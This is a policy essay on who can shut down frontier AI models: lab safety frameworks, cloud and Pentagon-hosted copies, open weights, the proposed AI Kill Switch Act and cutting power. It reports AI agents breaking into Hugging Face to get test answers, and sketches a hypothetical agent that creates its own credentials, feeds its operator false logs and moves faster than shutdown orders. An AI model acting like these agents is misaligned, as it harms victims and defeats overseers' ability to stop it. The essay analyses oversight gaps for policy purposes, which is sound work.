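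The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph, which says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but gives none of the definitions. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rightly calls the section thin. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which company body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it recommends appointing an executive risk officer.

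Google may be clear internally about who could withdraw Gemini, but the public knows less about that than about who would respond to a Gmail alarm. Google engineers have published how many people should be on call for an ordinary Google service and how many minutes they have to respond.

One passage in Google DeepMind's framework comes close to addressing whether staff can shut a model down. It sets a threshold for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their surroundings that the lab can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". The lab says it will periodically assess the risk from such a model and, if necessary, add safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning. It doesn't promise to check that staff can still stop the model, which would be an obvious test to add.

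Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to deployment decisions, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. So nobody at xAI would be required to act on an alarming test result, though the company's engineers could still act if its leaders told them to.

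Meta did better. The institute credits it with a more detailed framework that includes provisions on loss of control, but recommends that Meta set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An engineer at a company known for enforcing such agreements is less likely to say publicly that an emergency procedure doesn't work. The institute's summary doesn't mention deputies, shutdown drills or headcounts at either company.

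### What Anthropic used to promise

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy covered emergencies in more detail. The first, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if Anthropic could not yet protect a model properly, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or sending questions on one subject to a less capable model. If those were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a weaker one, though it expected to need to do this only rarely.

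In that version, Anthropic also promised to write procedures for several emergencies, including severe jailbreaks of deployed models, and to restrict access when nothing else would work. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and these commitments are no longer in it. Less than four months later, it had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak. The eventual solution, a classifier that passed risky requests to Opus 4.8, closely resembled the first step in the old policy. On 8 July, 26 days after the withdrawal, Anthropic issued version 3.4 with five changes concerning research automation, risk reports, redactions and outside reviewers. None of them deals with how to withdraw a model, although Anthropic had just done so for the first time on this scale.

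Anthropic said it gave up its unconditional promises because one developer can't make the world safe alone. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were unpersuaded and complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It also noted that when the labs now endorse a pause, they mean one in which companies in several countries stop together.

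Anthropic's argument about competition has some force against long pauses in development, and it explains why the company dropped its promise to pause. It doesn't explain why the company also dropped its promise to run exercises. A company doesn't fall behind its rivals by spending an afternoon practising a withdrawal, or by deciding who acts when the chief executive is unavailable. It might even gain an advantage, because a well-rehearsed team should cause less disruption when a government order or a serious fault forces a stop.

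Anthropic may still run emergency exercises. In June it withdrew two models from customers worldwide in one evening, which suggests reasonable preparation, or at least capable staff. But it could stop the exercises without telling anyone. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the current version doesn't promise emergency exercises, so a reviewer would have no such commitment to check.

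### OpenAI's critical threshold

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July that several experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

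A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this case did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

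OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported the critics but conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the flaws the agents used might not have covered "all severity levels". The critics still had the better case, since this doubt affects only the first route. The agents had a general goal, to do well on a test, and chose on their own to break into another company to get the answers. That fits the second route well, unless OpenAI could show that Hugging Face was poorly defended or that the methods were not new.

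OpenAI did much of what the framework required. By the day Nolan's article appeared, it had halted nearly all work on Internal Model 1 and its derivatives. It also paused a significant share of the work on Astra after concluding in August that the model might have reached the Critical level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". But staff could still use Astra with tools under the new monitoring.

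A promise to "halt further development" also doesn't settle whether customers can keep using a model that is already on sale. A few of the agents in the breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High, the level below Critical, but if it had decided that Sol was Critical, the promise would have left that question open.

Critics had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework once before. In February they said it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour that the model's High rating for hacking required. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not shown. In both disputes, the company itself decided whether its promise applied. A commitment to stop at a threshold therefore depends on a few people being willing to say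 that a model has crossed it.

In the month of the breach, OpenAI dissolved the team most closely associated with that job. The Next Web reports that the preparedness team had owned the Preparedness Framework, and that the company described the team's closure as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. There is no evidence that the closure slowed the response in July. It probably didn't change how many people could stop a model either, because infrastructure and security engineers are more likely to hold the necessary permissions. But OpenAI now needs somebody else to tell those engineers that a threshold has been crossed. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

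OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the new version will combine the safeguards for training and deployment, and that outside organisations will help with the revision. OpenAI could use the revision to say who may withdraw a model from the public, which would be more useful in an emergency than a better definition of Critical.

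### What outsiders can check

The most direct public question about emergency readiness comes from a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), companies could say which of these measures they had in place:

- the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year that included internal copies
- the ability to tighten safeguards or restrict features worldwide, tested in the same way
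- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past year
- a written emergency plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- contacts at government agencies for each kind of risk, and a plan for reaching them within 24 hours

In a comment on this question, Anthropic referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its transparency website. In the policy in force at the time, Anthropic promised to run exercises, but readers can't learn from that promise whether any took place or how they went.

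Five of the nine companies answered the institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That is plausible, because an employee who wants the company to hold a drill can point out that it will otherwise have to leave a survey question blank.

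The survey's standards are modest, but OpenAI has missed the first, a 12-hour limit, at least once. Its rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took around 24 hours, though OpenAI may have deliberately gone slowly to keep ChatGPT stable. Twelve hours would also be too long in some emergencies. OpenAI's agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a company that took the full 12 hours would have stopped them only about an hour before they finished.

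The answers also depend on what a company knows about itself. OpenAI could have passed a test covering every internal copy on its list and still missed the checkpoint its staff found on 29 July. A company could also satisfy every item with only one incident commander and one engineer per shift, without revealing how many people are on the duty roster.

A stricter check would need someone inside the lab. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document for developers, has a section on readiness for serious incidents, so METR evidently considers the subject part of a proper framework. But no outside evaluator appears to have published a test of how quickly a frontier lab can stop a model, or of how many people it takes.

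In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. According to the announcement, Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions to the team's reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays.

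Anthropic's stated purpose is broad enough to include shutdown readiness, but it does not commit the company to having anyone examine that readiness. At OpenAI, each assessor works within an agreed scope, so whether shutdown readiness is examined depends on the individual agreement. METR's earlier agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own response to the Hugging Face breach, so METR could not establish how many people had stopped the model.

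An assessor with an employee's access could learn in one night most of what the frameworks leave out. With a few senior people's agreement, the assessor would ask whoever was on call at 4 a.m. on a Sunday to stop a test model running on the same systems as the deployed one. The assessor would time each step, count the people who took part, and record whether anyone on duty had the authority to act. The assessor would then compare the company's list of running copies with what was actually using its chips.

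### Whether to publish the numbers

The labs have not publicly made a detailed case for keeping this information secret, but one is easy to make. Publishing the names of people who can halt a model would tell extortionists whom to approach. Anthropic's general reasons for redacting its risk reports include protecting personal privacy and withholding information that someone could use to cause harm, and both would apply to a list of people with emergency access.

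Publishing such numbers can also help an attacker. If a company disclosed that only three people could stop its model at night, an attacker would know that they only had to distract those three. A published response time would show how long an attack could last before anyone intervened. Models also learn from public documents, so a misaligned model might learn about the procedure meant to stop it.

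These are good reasons not to publish names, locations or the steps of the procedure, but weaker reasons to withhold everything. The chief executives and safety leaders who would probably order a stop are already public figures. The engineers are the ones who need protection, and a determined attacker can guess who many of them are from their job titles. A company has to protect them with approval rules and secure accounts whether or not it publishes a headcount.

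Companies have published comparable figures without obvious harm. Cloudflare did so for its emergency access and its drill, and Anthropic gives a minimum number of readers for its risk reports. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also estimated that its security standard would require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, which would be 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000.

A minimum is safer to publish than an exact number. A lab could announce, for example, that at least six people had been able to stop all copies of its public models at every hour of the past quarter. It could add that in two unannounced drills, one of them watched by an outside assessor, staff had removed the model from the menu in under 15 minutes and ended all computation in under 90 minutes. Customers, governments and the company's own employees would learn a good deal from this, while an attacker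 would learn little except that the company was prepared.

Disclosure is hardest for a lab where only one or two people can shut down a deployed model. Publishing that number would expose a weakness before the lab could fix it, but this is also when outsiders have the strongest reason to know. Cloudflare revealed how few people had held access only after it had started giving access to more. A lab could similarly tell its assessors the current number in confidence, agree on a deadline for improving it, and publish the old and new numbers after that date. If the lab missed the deadline, the assessors could say so without revealing the number.

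## Copies of a model that its developer cannot switch off

Other organisations also run copies of a developer's model. If the developer published the number of its staff who can shut the model down, that number would cover only the copies they can stop. The developer has some influence over a copy on a partner's cloud, less over one in a closed government network, and almost none over copies that others run from published weights.

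### Models on another company's cloud

Anthropic's engineers presumably start and stop Claude themselves on the machines the company rents from Amazon for its own service, but on Bedrock, Amazon runs the model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Bedrock deploys each developer's models from a dedicated account that the developer can't access, so an Anthropic engineer can't log in and stop those copies. Consistent with this, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access to its models on 12 June.

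The developer usually can't see what the copies are doing either, because Amazon doesn't pass on customers' requests or the model's answers. But for certain models, AWS requires customers to let Bedrock keep their data and share it with the developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated tools may also look for breaches of Amazon's rules or the developer's. With most models, Amazon or a customer would probably notice trouble first and would have to tell the developer.

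A developer acting alone can switch off its own service and decline to supply new versions. AWS describes in detail how it handles data, but does not say how many people at Amazon can disable a model or who they are.

The people who can shut down the model therefore work at two companies. One person at Amazon with the right access could presumably stop Bedrock's copies without Anthropic's help, though the contract between the companies might forbid it. If Anthropic sees the danger, rather than Amazon, at least one person at each company has to respond. If a developer and its three cloud partners each have an independent 95% chance of reaching the right person in time, the developer and any one partner will both respond about 90% of the time, but all four will respond only about 81% of the time.

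AWS and Anthropic plan for AWS to run Claude in customers' own buildings. The customer's staff who can get to the power supply would then be a third group of people who could shut it down.

AWS presents confidentiality as an advantage of Bedrock. A dishonest employee at the developer can't read a customer's data there and, without access to the account, shouldn't be able to tamper with the copy the customer uses. The same lack of access prevents the developer's on-call engineer from switching that copy off.

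### Claude in the Pentagon's networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and days later the department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

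Anthropic sued, and the two sides argued in court over whether the company could switch Claude off inside military systems. The department's case began with a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this fear came partly from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude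 or shut it off before or during an operation.

In April, Anthropic said in a 96-page filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was in classified military networks, Newsday reports. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company said it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" there.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the technology, drawing on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to the department or to a main contractor, but has no further part in deploying it and can't see the department's prompts. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies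 test before the department decides whether to install it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government had just as strong an interest in disproving it. The government controlled the networks, yet it offered the court no evidence that Anthropic could reach an installed copy. Michael's first declaration mentioned a shutdown in mid-operation, but the second, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". On 27 August the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. That finding rests on statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not contradict, rather than on an independent inspection.

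The two sides still disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model before delivering it. At a hearing in May, a Justice Department lawyer said the military feared that Anthropic might build in restrictions "that the government isn’t aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Huamani (2026) reports that government lawyers have also argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

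The D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted much of this on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a 2–1 ruling on a parallel designation under a different and broader law. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In one known case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

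Bot Mutiny reports that the majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". This response does not depend on Anthropic being able to reach an installed copy. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to do so.

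The steps Anthropic can take before it delivers a model are of little use for an emergency stop. The company has to decide months in advance to train the model to refuse, and the refusal covers only one kind of task. If the company withholds the next version, the old one keeps running.

### How the agencies stopped using it

In a closed installation, the customer and its contractors control the off switch. The federal court for the Northern District of California records that many agencies acted within days of Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for other agencies, announced on the day of the order that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. The government's personnel office blocked access, Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and Homeland Security's leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. As far as the court's account shows,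 none of these agencies needed Anthropic's help. Several only cut off their own staff's access, a milder step than stopping the model from running.

In early March the Defense Department's chief information officer gave the military much longer, telling its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. ASIS International, a security industry association, cites an estimate by the news site Defense One that removal would take at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked. Most of that time would go to replacing Claude. Someone with access could presumably stop the installed copies within minutes, but analysts and planners would lose a tool they relied on.

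The court papers do not give the number of officials and contractors who could shut down Claude Gov, but no one at Anthropic could. If the company discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, it would have to contact the department and persuade someone to act. In March 2026, the department had just described Anthropic as hostile. Anthropic also could not have looked at the department's prompts to find out whether such a flaw was already causing harm.

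A closed network protects the department from what Michael feared, a supplier cutting it off in the middle of an operation. The protection covers only the version already installed, since the department still depends on a developer for the next one.

### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three and a half hours and keep them on a single two-terabyte drive. Moonshot also released parts of the software it uses to run K3, including tools for operating AI agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). Other companies therefore need less help from Moonshot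 to run the model.

Moonshot can close its own service, and either Moonshot or Hugging Face, which hosts the files, can take down the download page. Neither can recall the copies that other people have made. A developer whose weights had been stolen couldn't recall the copies either, and might not know about the theft.

Pressure on hosting companies is probably the most effective of the partial measures that remain. K3's weights alone would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so few individuals can run the full model at home. Most users must rent machines or use a company that serves the model. If the largest hosts dropped it, much of its use would end within hours.

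But the only copies a host can easily withdraw are those it serves under the model's name. AWS tells customers how to block models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, throughout their organisations. The block covers models that staff deploy through two of Amazon's AI services, but not copies that customers have imported themselves or run directly on rented machines. Amazon could still cut off the machines, but it would first have to learn what was on them.

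Licences give a developer even less control. Moonshot released an earlier model, K2, under a standard permissive licence with one added condition. According to Willison, companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. Moonshot changed the terms for K3. A stricter licence could let a developer sue a large company that kept using a withdrawn model, but a criminal group would ignore it.

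The most reliable precautions are those a developer takes before releasing the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model for longer, or decide not to release them. Training the model to refuse requests is less reliable, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can train it further until it stops refusing.

These limits would matter less if downloadable models were far behind closed ones. In 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, undermined many Western analysts' view that Chinese models trailed by at least six months, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The Decoder reports that K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. K3's weights were public by 27 July, 45 days after the U.S. government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

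High scores on popular benchmarks don't prove that K3 was as good as Fable 5 at hacking, the ability that worried the government. Developers of closed models have since released stronger ones, and the best downloadable models, including K3.1 Pro, are still some months behind. Even so, shutting down a closed model may make its abilities unavailable for only a few months.

Some users choose downloadable models because nobody can take them away. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company running K3 on its own machines is safe from a decision like that, and from a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. AWS makes a similar case for running a DeepSeek model locally, because the model then works independently of DeepSeek's data collection and customers keep control of their confidential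 information.

The people who control the machine running a copy of such a model can shut that copy down, but there is no finite list of people who could shut down every copy. Suppose 1,000 organisations hold the weights and each has a 99% chance of obeying a request to delete them. The chance that all of them obey is about one in 23,000, and on average ten would keep their copies. Any of those ten could then share the weights with people who had not been asked to delete them.

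## Government orders to shut down a model, and who would carry them out

A government can order a company to shut down a model even if no government employee could do it. In June 2026, staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in response to a letter from the Commerce Department. Congress had not passed a law for that situation. Several proposals since then would create one, and the AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed.

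### The legal basis of the June order

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published three days after the letter, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought Commerce was probably relying on its export regulations. These let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

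He found the legal framework plausible, but its reach depended on what Commerce was controlling. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. A control on any use of the running model would require treating remote use as an export, which regulators traditionally had not done for software used over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, which suggested that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

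A Harvard Law Review essay rejects the theory about dangerous answers because the letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone build.

Rozenshtein mainly objected that the letter was "standardless". Commerce had published no test for when a model is too dangerous to offer and no procedure for showing that a developer had fixed the problem. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to supply both. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

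Mozilla's technology chief made a similar argument in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, asking who gets to use such a switch and on what evidence. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, only blunt ones such as emergency export controls and private pressure.

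A lack of standards also makes an order harder to carry out. Engineers can't rehearse for an order if they can't predict its scope. On 12 June, Anthropic first had to work out that a ban on foreign users meant a ban on all users.

### Which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that this was days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in a major breach at Hugging Face. The breach probably affected the bill's publicity more than its drafting, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered its models were involved.

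The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as introduced, and there is no sign of a vote on it. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the 13 July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company is covered if it meets three tests:

- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one
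- it offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

The bill announced in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) could cover cloud companies as well, although its sponsors describe it as a rule for developers. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, and either would meet the bill's definition if it earned enough from those models. The government could then send an order directly to the company running the copies instead of to a developer that can't log in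 to them.

The definition works less well for copies in closed networks. Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems, and the Pentagon is not a covered company because it doesn't sell access to them. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to be able to stop those copies, which is the power the Defense Department told a court it feared. A developer that published its weights could not comply for the copies other people hold. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies release their weights, and could write exceptions for such cases.

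It is less clear whether the bill covers internal models. It applies to companies that sell access to a large system, but their duties extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include models that only their own staff use. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to be able to stop Internal Model 1. A laboratory that sold nothing would not be covered, however capable its models were.

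Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate abilities without defining the difference. The Secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

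### From an incident to an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
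- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting its monitors or obtaining its own weights without permission

The first kind isn't limited to interference by a model, so an employee who obstructed a shutdown could also trigger an order.

Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it requires an incident, not just a dangerous ability. Amazon's researchers found in June, by testing Fable 5, that it could help with hacking, but no public account describes an attack that used their technique. The Secretary therefore probably couldn't have used this power to order the withdrawal of 12 June. But the bill would leave export law as it is, so a government could still send another letter like Commerce's if it could not meet the new conditions.

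Concealment and loss of control, however, qualify without any minimum level of harm. A programming agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might qualify. The Secretary would then have to choose a response "proportionate" to the incident, and the bill gives little guidance on what that means.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A CyberScoop opinion article, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this leaves out the events that alarmed Congress, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The objection has some merit, because OpenAI could cite the exclusion in response to an order, though the government could reply that the agents had left the test when they left its closed environment. The bill could avoid this dispute by stating that the exclusion ends once a system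 acts outside its test environment.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the decision, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, which takes time, but does not need their agreement. If each of the four officials had a 90% chance of being available within the hour, all four would be available about 66% of the time. Cabinet departments have deputies and duty officers, which should improve those odds, but the bill has no exception for emergencies when one of the officials can't be reached.

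A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review. OpenAI's ten-day search for copies of Internal Model 1 is a good reason to require this verification.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, so the company would have to stop the model while it waited. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting one after the company has repaired the model.

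### What a company could leave undone

The bill has no requirements for staffing, drills or a contact who can be reached at night, and it sets no time limit for stopping a model. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming compliance. An order could set its own deadline for the stop, but nobody would have tested whether the company could meet it.

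A company with the right software and one engineer who knew how to use it could therefore satisfy the text's requirement to maintain a "technical capability", even if that engineer was asleep when the order came.

CISA could try to fill the gap by rule, arguing that a company isn't capable of shutting down a model if nobody is awake to do it. But a company could reply that "technical" refers only to equipment and software, and since 2024 American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. CISA would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could cover staff rotas and rehearsals.

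Under another clause of the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect, such as a shutdown switch that doesn't work, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but the clause makes no exception for a fault that appears during an emergency. A company that missed a running copy for ten days, as OpenAI did, might owe no penalty.

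The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger figure is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The fine alone would therefore be weakest against the largest developers, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to comply, and few companies would want to be seen resisting such an order.

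If CISA asked companies how many people could stop their models, the public would probably not learn the answer, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit.

### Cutting the electricity

If the developer can't or won't act, a government might try to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not lawfully do this quickly enough to stop a model. Their analysis covers a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. They suggest that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

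In their example, a developer licenses a closed model to a medium-sized company. The company trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it at a colocation data centre, where many firms rent space for their machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates extra credentials for itself and feeds the company false logs. The developer has no control over the machines, and the company doesn't know anything is wrong.

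Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the authorities may not find the machines. Answering requests takes far less computing than training does, so a model can run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the one where its developer trained it. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

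Electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The authorities might eventually get a court order, but an agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

Backup power is another of the five, because it kept data centres running in the two recent events that the paper cites. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in the summer of 2025 that left data centres on backup power for several days in Loudoun County, part of Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres. A year earlier, a transmission line failure in the state set off a brief disturbance involving 1.5 gigawatts.

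Data centres can also disconnect from the grid on their own. In 2026 they cut 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and several other states, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that grid policy has to address this behaviour as well as costs. Data centres install batteries and generators so that their machines keep working when they disconnect. A utility that cut off several large sites to stop a model could therefore disturb the supply to everyone else while the model kept running.

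The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but officials use them to keep the grid working. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports an October order that allows a power distributor to move large customers onto their backup supplies if necessary. A data centre told to switch would keep running on its own generators.

Cutting grid power to a data centre doesn't stop the machines unless somebody at the site also switches off the generators and batteries. A government order to the utility is therefore of little use without the cooperation of the data centre's operator, who could switch off the machines without involving the utility.

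### Whether the proposals neglect the people who would act

Colgan and colleagues think current proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a shutdown. They set out six escalating steps and list the parties who would have to act at each. The table compares these steps with the orders the Secretary could give under H.R. 9917.

| Step | Who would act | Could the Secretary order it? |
|---|---|---|
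| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | No, but covered companies must report incidents within 15 days |
| Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | Partly, if the company is covered |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Yes, if the company is covered |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | Only if the operator is itself a covered company |
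| Cut the network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operators | No |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | No |

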